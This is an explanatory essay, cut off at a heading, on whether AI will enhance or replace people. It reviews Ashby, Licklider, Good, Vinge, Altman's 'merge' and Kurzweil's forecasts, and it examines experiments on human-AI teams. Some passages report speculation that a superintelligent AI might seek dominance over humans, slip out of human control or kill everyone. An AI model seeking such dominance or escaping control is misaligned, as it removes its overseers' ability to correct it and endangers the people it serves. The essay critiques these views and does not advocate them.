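# Will AI Enhance People or Replace Them?

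## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as reasoning, writing, planning and recognising what a picture shows. Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over how such machines will affect people. Some expect AI to make people far more capable by supplying memory, calculation and advice, perhaps through a brain implant, while biotechnology improves the brain and body themselves. Others expect AI to remain separate from people, in the form of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human input. They expect these agents to take over people's work first and their decisions later. Both expectations are older than any machine that could fulfil them, and several of the writers who first set them out held both.

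### The terms

Enhancement means raising a person's mental or physical abilities above their normal level. A drug that sharpened a healthy adult's memory would be an enhancement, while one that gave a dementia patient her old memory back would be a restoration. Augmentation means using an external tool to raise what a person can achieve, whether or not her unaided abilities change. A spreadsheet augments an accountant even if she adds no faster without it than she did before. People who ask whether AI will "enhance" us may mean either. A merger goes further than both, coupling a person and an AI so closely that the two think or act as one system. Its advocates most often propose a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, without passing through muscles or senses.

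Researchers use the term "augmented human" loosely. Villa and El Ali (2026), in *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, observe that it overlaps in practice with "human enhancement", "augmented reality" and even "transhumanism". Their working definition of the field includes both restoring lost functions and extending normal ones. These are worth separating, because knowing that a device lets a paralysed patient type again gives us little idea what it would do for someone who can already type. Villa and El Ali also distinguish their field from transhumanism by its aims. Engineers of human augmentation mostly want incremental gains from devices that stay under the user's control, whereas transhumanists hope to pass beyond biological limits and become a new species.

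AI may replace people in three senses. It may replace them in tasks, by doing the work they did. It may replace them in decisions, by determining the outcome even when a human still signs off on it. And it may replace them as a species, by taking humanity's place in shaping the future.

An AI system can augment people while replacing them in one or two of these senses. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect working at a screen three feet across with the help of a computer he called the "clerk". The architect enters a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch walls, and the clerk redraws the building and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect can achieve more than any architect before him, although his unaided talent is unchanged. The clerk has replaced the draughtsmen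 who would have drawn those views and the assistant who would have calculated the glare, and none of them appear in the scene. If a later clerk proposes the whole building, and the architect approves it because he can no longer follow the reasoning, his buildings may be better than ever, but the clerk is making the decisions. The journalist John Markoff, in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024), sees the same contradiction in the whole tradition that Engelbart led. In his view, if computers make each mind more powerful, the world will need fewer people.

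### Amplifiers and partners

Engelbart took the phrase "intelligence amplifier" from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby argued that a society with problems beyond its understanding could not hope for a genius to solve them, because test results showed few people with an IQ over 150 and none over 200. He wrote that the Romans had faced a similar limit with muscle power, which breeding stronger slaves would not have overcome but the steam engine did. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Applied to an ordinary IQ of 100, that ratio gives Ashby's figure of an IQ of a million.

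To amplify intelligence, one has to say what it consists of, and Ashby's answer was selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. An equation of 13 symbols takes about 73 binary digits to encode, and Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. The mathematician's distinctive ability is to discard everything else. Selection can be amplified by splitting it into two stages, so that a small choice directs a much larger one. In Ashby's example, he hesitates between two plumbers and picks Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

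In a textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby explained that an amplifier works by supplementation, meaning that it gets its extra output by drawing on another supply. His example is a boy who moves heavy weights by getting his father to lift them. The designer of a crane knows that the driver's arm contributes nothing to the lift, but a man who uses the crane to load ships can rightly say that it has made him stronger. Much of the later disagreement over enhancement and replacement is between these two points of view.

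Ashby's design for an intelligence amplifier, the first on paper, left people to choose the aims and the machine to decide nearly everything else, so it would have replaced everyone in decisions except the person who set the targets. The machine would be given a social problem as a few conditions (fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, a minimum family income of £500 a year) and would search for a form of organisation that met them. Once built and connected, it was to run "without further reference to the designer". Historians of computing usually put Ashby on the side of partnership, which fits this design badly. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, credit him with the view that intelligence emerges from the interaction of people and machines, and contrast his work with the programme of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which set out to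 simulate every feature of intelligence in a machine.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership between people and computers, modelled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He distinguished this from two existing arrangements. In the older one, tools merely extend a human arm or eye. In the newer one, automation, engineers try to replace people entirely, but operators remain to do whatever proved infeasible to automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider based his case for a third arrangement on a study of himself. In 1957 he logged his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time on preparation, such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He had also been choosing problems by whether the clerical work was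 feasible. He knew that a sample of one proved little, but it suggested a division of labour in which people set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while computers do the routine work in between.

Licklider's paper is the founding text of human-machine partnership, but it presents the partnership as an interim stage. He conceded to enthusiasts for artificial intelligence that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little significant military thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought those years should be the most creative in human history.

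Engelbart held that the intelligence being amplified belongs to the whole system of trained person, language, methods and machine. He pointed out that a person in a modern society is already heavily augmented by four things: artifacts, language, methods of working, and training in the use of all three. To show how much depends on the artifacts, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His script became slower, larger and less precise. He argued that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and reasoned in different ways. He saw the computer as the next improvement to the pencil. He accepted the term "intelligence amplification" only if it implied no attempt to raise native human intelligence, so in the terms above he was promising augmentation rather than enhancement.

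### Machines that outdo their makers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the rival expectation its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The current word is superintelligence. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

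Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong, because it follows only if designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. He was less certain about the outcome. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, but a few pages later he valued it at a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He put it more starkly in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in an online collection. Good wrote that machines would take over all the problems of science, people would no longer need to work, and the result would be utopia or extermination depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Like Licklider, he expected partnership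 to come first, with the best intellectual feats coming from people and machines in very close relationship until the ultraintelligent machine arrived.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated the two traditions as routes to the same outcome, intelligence greater than human. He listed four ways it might appear: a computer could reach it, a large network together with its users could "wake up" into it, interfaces could become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain itself. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that what he called intelligence amplification was probably the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He judged that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top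 marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he reported that he could not show this. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. Even in his most hopeful scenario, in which humans become their own successors, Vinge saw that a mind that grows for long enough may feel little kinship with the person it started as. If so, enhancement taken to its limit would also end with humans being replaced by another kind of being, though more gently.

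### Altman's argument for a merger

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that merging with AI is "probably our best-case scenario". He thinks superhuman AI is coming because people eventually build whatever the laws of physics allow, unless they destroy themselves first. Humans and AI would then be two species that each want to be dominant on the planet and beyond, and they would come into conflict because only one can be. Merging would avoid this by making them one species. Otherwise, he expects humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do) for digital intelligence and fade into a side branch of evolution.

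The weakest premise is that an AI would want dominance. Humans acquired that desire through evolution, and an AI need not share it. Good had treated a machine's aims as something its builders must supply. If they can give it the aim of serving people, there is no conflict and no need to merge. Otherwise, Altman needs to explain why a machine with hostile aims would agree to merge with people. Elon Musk has presented his brain-implant company, Neuralink, as a way for people to keep control of AI. Markoff raises a related concern that such a close connection could just as well let AI control people.

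Altman also uses "merge" loosely. He writes that it could mean electrodes in the brain or all of us becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believes the merge has already begun, citing as evidence that "our phones control us", that social media feeds determine how we feel, and that he finds it very hard to resist what algorithms push him to do. By the definitions above, these examples describe replacement in decisions, and none of them suggests one system thinking with one purpose.

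The critic Émile Torres also disputes the conclusion, but on different grounds. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) quotes Altman's 2016 remark that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and describes his enthusiasm for uploading brains to the cloud. Torres replies that if people can join the AI's species only by becoming digital, then the merge itself ends the human species. Whether that follows depends on what makes a being human and whether a person could survive such a change. But the objection does show that a merger cannot simply be counted as enhancement.

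### What "mainly" would have to mean

Opinions now range more widely than they did in these texts. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, forecasts that people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence many times over by 2045. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company. Its stated mission, quoted in *Το σχέδιο του Σαμ Άλτμαν* (in.gr, 2026), is to "maximize human ability, agency and experience". In May 2026 he described OpenAI's aim as building tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them", according to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026). Elmqvist and colleagues think the result depends on who controls the design, and they want the workers and communities who live with AI systems to help build them. Markoff wants a clear line between human and machine, with interfaces that people can take off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,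 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone.

These people are not all answering the same question, though the word "mainly" makes that hard to see. In Ashby's telephone call, the secretary did more than fifteen times as much selecting as he did, but his choice settled which plumber came. Someone who counts tasks will report that AI is replacing people long before someone who tracks who makes the decisions does, and both may have their facts right.

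An answer also has to specify which people it covers, since greatly enhancing a few while billions stay unchanged would produce Vinge's elite and hardly enhance humanity. It has to specify what people are being compared with. A woman with twice her grandmother's abilities is better off compared with earlier people, but she may be insignificant in a world run by machines a thousand times as capable. It also has to specify a date, because in Licklider's and Good's view partnership comes first and machine dominance later, so the right answer could change from "enhance" to "replace" within a decade or so.

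The question is best read as one about human agency, meaning people's capacity to form their own aims and to have their choices determine what happens, because that seems to be what people on all sides care about. On this reading, AI mainly enhances people over a given period if most of them can do more than before and their choices still determine what happens. It mainly replaces them if events would turn out much the same whatever they chose. The loss of tasks alone does not show which has happened, because a person whose work a machine has taken over may have lost a burden, or she may have lost the income and bargaining power that made her choices matter.

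## The argument that human abilities could grow by orders of magnitude

Ray Kurzweil has argued for longer than almost anyone that AI will multiply most people's abilities. He forecasts that by 2045, people joined to AI will be roughly a million times as intelligent as they are now. That is an increase of about six orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He calls this event the Singularity, a term he borrowed from mathematics and the physics of black holes. He uses it as a metaphor for a change too large for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, not to claim that anything will become infinite.

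### Kurzweil's argument in steps

The argument of Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper. Each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, which Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. A dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and the amount doubles about every sixteen months.
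2. Engineers can extend the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the higher thinking, by linking it to computers. In the 2030s they will connect its upper levels to layers of "virtual neurons", simulated brain cells running in distant data centres.
3. The machine part of such a mind keeps growing, while the biological part does not. Evolution took about 100,000 years to add each cubic inch to the human brain. By the time the link works, the machine part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.
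4. Human intelligence will therefore expand "many millions-fold" by 2045.

The arithmetic of the last step is correct. Going from a few thousand times a mind's natural capacity in the early 2030s to a few million times takes ten more doublings, or a little over 13 years at sixteen months each. But Kurzweil's argument also depends on a premise he mostly takes for granted, that computing capacity attached to a brain becomes the person's own intelligence. His reasons are that extra layers of neocortex would allow more complex and abstract thought, and that electronics run at several billion cycles a second, compared with a few hundred for neurons.

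### How the dates have fared

Kurzweil has kept to 2045 for two decades, but the size of the increase he predicts has changed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In an October 2025 lecture, he said that human intelligence would expand a millionfold, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. These figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one measures new machine intelligence against that of all humanity, rather than growth in people's own intelligence. The calculation he originally used to arrive at 2045 has not held up well.

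AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs that calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations a second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations a second and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines would match all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and each year's machines would have a billion times humanity's capacity. AI Impacts finds no reason why the disruption should wait until then if new machines would already match humanity in the early 2030s. The growth rate is also a problem, because going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years requires a doubling every five months or so. Kurzweil now reports a doubling every sixteen months, and at that rate the amount of computing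 $1,000 buys would grow by a factor of a little under a thousand over the same period.

Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have done much better than his forecasts about brains. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass a strict Turing test, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is the machine. A 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared earlier forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little. The heads of AI companies were the only group that had mostly expected too much, though only by a little.

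Kurzweil expected in 2005 that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would mature in the same decade. Neither has happened. He now says that molecule-sized robots will enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s, while the interface company he joined in September 2026 is still experimenting on mice (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026). At a San Francisco conference in April 2026, he predicted that by the early 2030s people would find it hard to tell whether a thought came from their brain or from AI (이, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, 2026). He expected AI to enter the brain without surgery in the mid to late 2030s. This order is odd because the merger would come several years before the technology that is supposed to bring it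 about for most people.

Kurzweil's overall record is disputed. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. A reviewer in Nautilus objected that he treats technological progress as a straight line, when its history has many diversions and dead ends. This objection is fair for his brain forecasts but weaker for the price of computing, which has followed his trend through several changes of hardware.

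Some technology leaders went further in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Altman and Musk both announced that the singularity had arrived, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of standing in its "foothills". They were talking about AI that improves too fast for people to keep up with, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's merger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, sees the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but points out that current systems do not keep learning from their work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the people announcing the singularity had not defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he concluded that "we are clearly not there yet" on Kurzweil's definition, in which humans become much smarter through brain-computer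 interfaces, and he is plainly right about that.

### Enhanced people designing better enhancements

Kurzweil's case relies on computers getting cheaper, but one could also argue from people getting smarter. Suppose a company that makes brain implants gives them to its own engineers. The engineers think a little better and design a better implant, which they then receive themselves, and the cycle repeats. Good's intelligence explosion would then take place in people instead of machines.

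The pace of improvement depends on the gain per round (how much each implant improves its wearers' ability to design the next one) and the time per round. If both stay constant, ability grows by the same percentage each year, like savings at compound interest. For the loop to accelerate, the gains have to get larger or the rounds shorter. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the loop stalls. For example, if the first implant improved design ability by 50 per cent, the second improved that new level by 25 per cent, the third by a further 12.5 per cent, and so on, the designers would never get past about 2.4 times their original ability. The implant must also improve whatever is holding the designers back. Better memory will not help much if they are waiting for experimental results.

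The time each round takes is the harder condition for people to meet. A millionfold gain requires twenty doublings. If each generation of implant doubled ability and took ten years to develop, this would take two centuries. To fit it between 2030 and 2045, the company would have to finish a generation every nine months. In that time, surgeons would have to operate, the engineers would have to heal and learn to use the device, and doctors would have to watch for harm. Cleverer engineers could shorten the design stage, but their greater ability would not make their brains heal faster.

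Software has none of these delays. A developer can change a program, test it within hours or days, and copy the better version onto every machine at once. If we assume one doubling a month, just as we assumed the ten years above, twenty doublings would take twenty months.

Kurzweil draws the same contrast. The "redesign cycle" in his 2005 book belongs to machine intelligence, which has access to its own design and improves itself until unenhanced people can no longer follow. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes his 2024 book, where he writes that removing humans from the loop of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress". In his scheme, people do not have to redesign themselves as fast as machines do, because they benefit from the machines' improvements by being connected to them. He also predicts that simulated "digital trials" will replace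 slow medical trials on humans. But a simulated trial of a brain implant would need a good model of the brain, which is one of the things he expected too early.

### The slowest part

Connecting a fast machine to a slow brain does not make the brain any faster. How much the pair can gain depends on how much of the work stays in the brain, and a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives the limit. Take a task that an unaided person finishes in one unit of time. Let *s* be the share of the work that stays in her brain, and let a machine do the rest *k* times as fast as she could. Her part still takes *s*, the machine's part takes (1 − *s*)/*k*, and so

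speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

The speedup cannot exceed 1/*s*, however fast the machine becomes. The table gives this limit for invented values of *s*, because nobody has measured what share of an enhanced person's thinking would stay in the brain.

| Share left to the brain | Machine 1,000 times as fast | Machine 1,000,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
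| 1% | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| One millionth | 999 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the brain still does 1 per cent of the work, the whole task can be sped up at most 100 times. A machine a thousand times as fast as the brain already gives a 91-fold speedup, and making it another thousand times faster raises that only to about 100. Exponentially cheaper computing therefore brings sharply diminishing returns unless the brain's share keeps falling. For a millionfold speedup, the brain can do at most a millionth of the work, even if the machine does the rest instantly. In a task that would take an unaided person a working year of 2,000 hours, a millionth is about seven seconds.

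The formula assumes that brain and machine take turns, when they could often work at the same time. It counts only speed, not the quality of the answers. It also holds the task fixed, although people with powerful tools usually take on bigger tasks, in which their own share of the work may be much smaller than before. Accounting for any of these would allow a larger total gain, but if the brain keeps working at its old pace, the extra gain comes from the machine contributing more.

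The millionfold gain in intelligence that Kurzweil forecasts therefore requires the brain to do only a negligible share of the thinking, because a brain that did a noticeable share would be a bottleneck and limit the gain to a factor of tens or hundreds. It is then hard to see why anyone should describe the result as a more intelligent human being.

Kurzweil accepts that the biological part of our intelligence will become negligible. He wrote in 2005 that the machine portion would "predominate" in the 2030s, and he does not see this as a loss, because he counts that portion as part of us. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he argues that people created AI and that building it is "a way of us expanding who we are". That argument is weak as it stands, because creating something does not by itself give people its abilities, just as parents do not acquire their children's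 talents.

Kurzweil's work offers material for a better argument. People already leave much of their mental work to processes they do not follow. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the neocortex. Kurzweil describes how it stores routines for signing one's name or catching a ball and runs them without conscious attention, yet nobody thinks it has replaced its owner. If virtual neurons served a person in the same way, it might not matter that they outnumbered her own by a million to one. The comparison is weaker on control, because a cerebellum grows up with its owner and nobody else can switch it off or alter it, whereas a company would run the data centre that hosted the virtual neurons.

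Another reply is that the person can set the goals and leave the work to the machine. Seven seconds are enough to choose a destination, and a small choice can direct a large amount of work, as Ashby's choice of plumber did. On this view, the person's share of the work is the wrong thing to measure. This is the strongest reply to the dilemma because it fits what people care about in their own agency. But to choose well among complicated aims, a person has to understand them, and that understanding takes place in the slow, human part of the process.

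Kitamura (2025) builds a simple model of this difficulty in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. A machine linked to the brain can add processing capacity without limit. Kitamura then assumes that whatever makes a decision validly the person's own must happen in her brain, and that the information passing between brain and machine cannot exceed what the brain can process. Together, these assumptions put a fixed limit on how much genuine consent she can give, however powerful the machine. The conclusion depends on both assumptions, and Kitamura offers no data for either. Still, the model distinguishes what the system can do from what the person can knowingly approve, and Kurzweil's millionfold increase applies only to what the system can do.

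The goal-setting reply also makes the merger look less necessary. A person who sets goals and leaves the rest to a machine could do so by talking to an AI agent on her desk, which would be augmentation rather than enhancement. Kurzweil argues for going further because phones and other external devices slow down access to AI. A faster connection would help, but by Kitamura's reasoning it would soon deliver more information than the person could take in.

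The remaining option is to change the brain itself. If the biological part ran *b* times as fast, the ceiling would rise from 1/*s* to *b*/*s*. Doubling the brain's speed would be a remarkable achievement, but it would raise the ceiling in the 1 per cent case only from 100 to 200. Reaching a million would take a brain 10,000 times as fast, and no known drug or gene comes close. Kitamura considers adding brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, they raise the ceiling on consent as well as on capacity, but the model also assumes that the risk to the person's identity grows with the amount of tissue. Replacing neurons with electronics could in principle make the brain 10,000 times as fast, if the person survived the replacement.

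### A million times what?

These multiples are rarely multiples of intelligence. An IQ score is a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and score everyone else by how far above or below average they are for their age. A score of 150 means doing better than all but about one person in 2,300. It does not mean being one and a half times as intelligent as the average person, just as finishing second in a race does not mean running twice as fast as the person who finishes fourth. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, but only about eight billion people are alive to be ranked. Early testers did calculate IQ as a ratio, dividing a child's "mental age" by her actual age, but this fails for adults because performance on the tests stops rising with age. Ashby's IQ of a million therefore has no meaning as an IQ.

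People and AI are also hard to compare on a single scale. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. A single multiple comparing them would have to average over all these tasks, so it would depend on which ones were included.

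Kurzweil's multiples are multiples of computing capacity, which has a ratio scale, but ability does not rise in proportion to it. By his own figures, the computing that a dollar buys increased by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, and nobody would say that computer programs became 2.8 billion times as intelligent. In an example from his book, a program looks for a proof that takes twenty steps, with ten possible moves at each step, so it has 10²⁰ combinations to search. Each further step multiplies the search by ten, so a million times as much computing extends the longest proof it can find by exhaustive search from 20 steps to 26.

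More computing can also bring larger gains than this. Neural networks, the method behind current AI, were known in the 1960s, but for decades their designers lacked the computing power and data to make large ones work. When both became cheap enough, in the 2010s, the networks began to solve problems that no earlier method had solved. A millionfold increase in capacity could therefore mean slightly longer proofs or a new kind of ability, and the size of the increase isn't enough to predict which.

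Some components of ability, such as speed and memory, can be compared as ratios. A person who finishes in six minutes what used to take her an hour is ten times as fast, though she may only reach the same answers sooner. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A person could also remember ten times as many facts as before, which would be a real gain even if she reasoned no better with them.

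Output is the easiest measure to multiply, as Ashby's workman shows, whether one counts theorems, designs or tonnes lifted. It is also the least useful measure of enhancement, because a firm's output per employee rises both when a machine makes each worker more productive and when it replaces most of them.

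## What people gain and lose by working with AI tools

Many people already work with AI, and researchers have measured how well they do. In most of the experiments, the AI proposes an answer, and the person checks it and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Some researchers show participants the AI's answer immediately, while others ask participants for their own answer first and let them change it after seeing the AI's, to measure the effect of the advice.

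A team made up of a person and an AI can be compared with two benchmarks. The first is the person working alone. If she does better with the AI than without it, the AI has augmented her. The second is the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. Researchers call it synergy or complementarity when the team beats this second benchmark. Many studies report only the first comparison, but the second is more relevant to whether AI will replace people. If a doctor with an AI makes more mistakes than the AI by itself, her hospital could improve its diagnoses by taking her out of the process. It would need some other reason to keep her in it, such as the law or her patients' wishes.

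### Beating the person but not the AI

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients, with these invented results.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 5 |

Alone, the doctor is right about 70 patients and the AI about 85. They disagree about 35. Suppose she has no idea which of them is mistaken in those cases, and simply takes the AI's side in a share *p* of them. The number of right answers is then

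60 + 25*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 70 + 15*p*.

If she sides with the AI half the time, the team gets 77.5 right on average, compared with 70 for her alone and 85 for the AI alone. The team reaches 85 only if she always defers to the AI, in which case she contributes nothing.

To do better than the AI, she has to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If she always could, the team would be right about 95 patients. In practice she will sometimes overrule the AI when it was right, and each of those mistakes cancels out one error she catches. If she corrects eight of its errors, she can reject at most seven of its correct answers and still do better than the AI.

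Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule for teams that keep any answer both members agree on. When the AI is the more accurate member, such a team beats both the person and the AI if and only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI. This condition is hard to meet because the AI, being more accurate, is usually right when the two disagree. In the example, it is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements.

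A person can improve on an AI's prediction if she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts when a man will go to the cinema. However good the formula is, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The danger is that people will also overrule a formula when they mistakenly think they have found such an exception.

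### Chess

Chess players publicly tried working with computers long before most other professions did. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a chess program during the games. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

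In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters took part with powerful computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary PCs. They were good at choosing which positions their programs should examine more deeply and which program to follow when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, or a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Average Is Over* (2013), took freestyle teams as a model for the jobs of the future.

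Their advantage depended on chess programs making mistakes that a person could find, and the programs kept improving. The best now have ratings of about 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two rating scales aren't directly comparable, but on a single scale a gap of 700 points would mean that the weaker side scored fewer than two points in a hundred games. A player who overrules a program that strong is nearly always wrong. Correspondence players, who may use programs and take days over a move, still choose the openings and decide where the programs should search for longer, but at the top level nearly all their games are draws. People clearly improved on the best programs for perhaps 15 years, which is also how long Licklider guessed human-computer symbiosis would be useful.

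Chess may exaggerate how quickly this happens elsewhere, because both players and programs see the whole board. A chess position has no broken legs.

### Experiments with earlier AI

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. They put the different tests on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better member alone by 0.23. Teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

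One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

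Teams of people and AI may do better at creating things than at choosing between options. On writing and other open-ended work, teams scored an average of 0.19 above their better member, but with only 34 comparisons this could easily be chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate the best language models and mostly used simpler systems that sort cases into categories. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what teams achieve today. But the finding that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better has held up well. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets in which clinicians answered before seeing the AI's answer.

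| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the first four rows, the AI did better than the clinicians, and the team scored between the two. In the last three, the clinicians did slightly better than the AI, and the team beat both. When radiologists overruled the AI on knee scans, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so they would have done better to accept its readings. The large gain on spinal fractures comes from seven orthopaedists reading only 12 X-rays. Five of the seven data sets used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those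 of a real one.

If this pattern continues, people will improve on AI in fewer tasks as it gets better, as happened in chess. Better training might slow this down. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right, which people need to know to work out which of the AI's answers to distrust.

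When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, teams did worse than their better member by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty includes zero. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative, and none of the original researchers assigned feedback at random. Lack of feedback is still a plausible reason why explanations alone had so little effect in the original analysis, because a fluent explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is correct.

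### Doctors with language models

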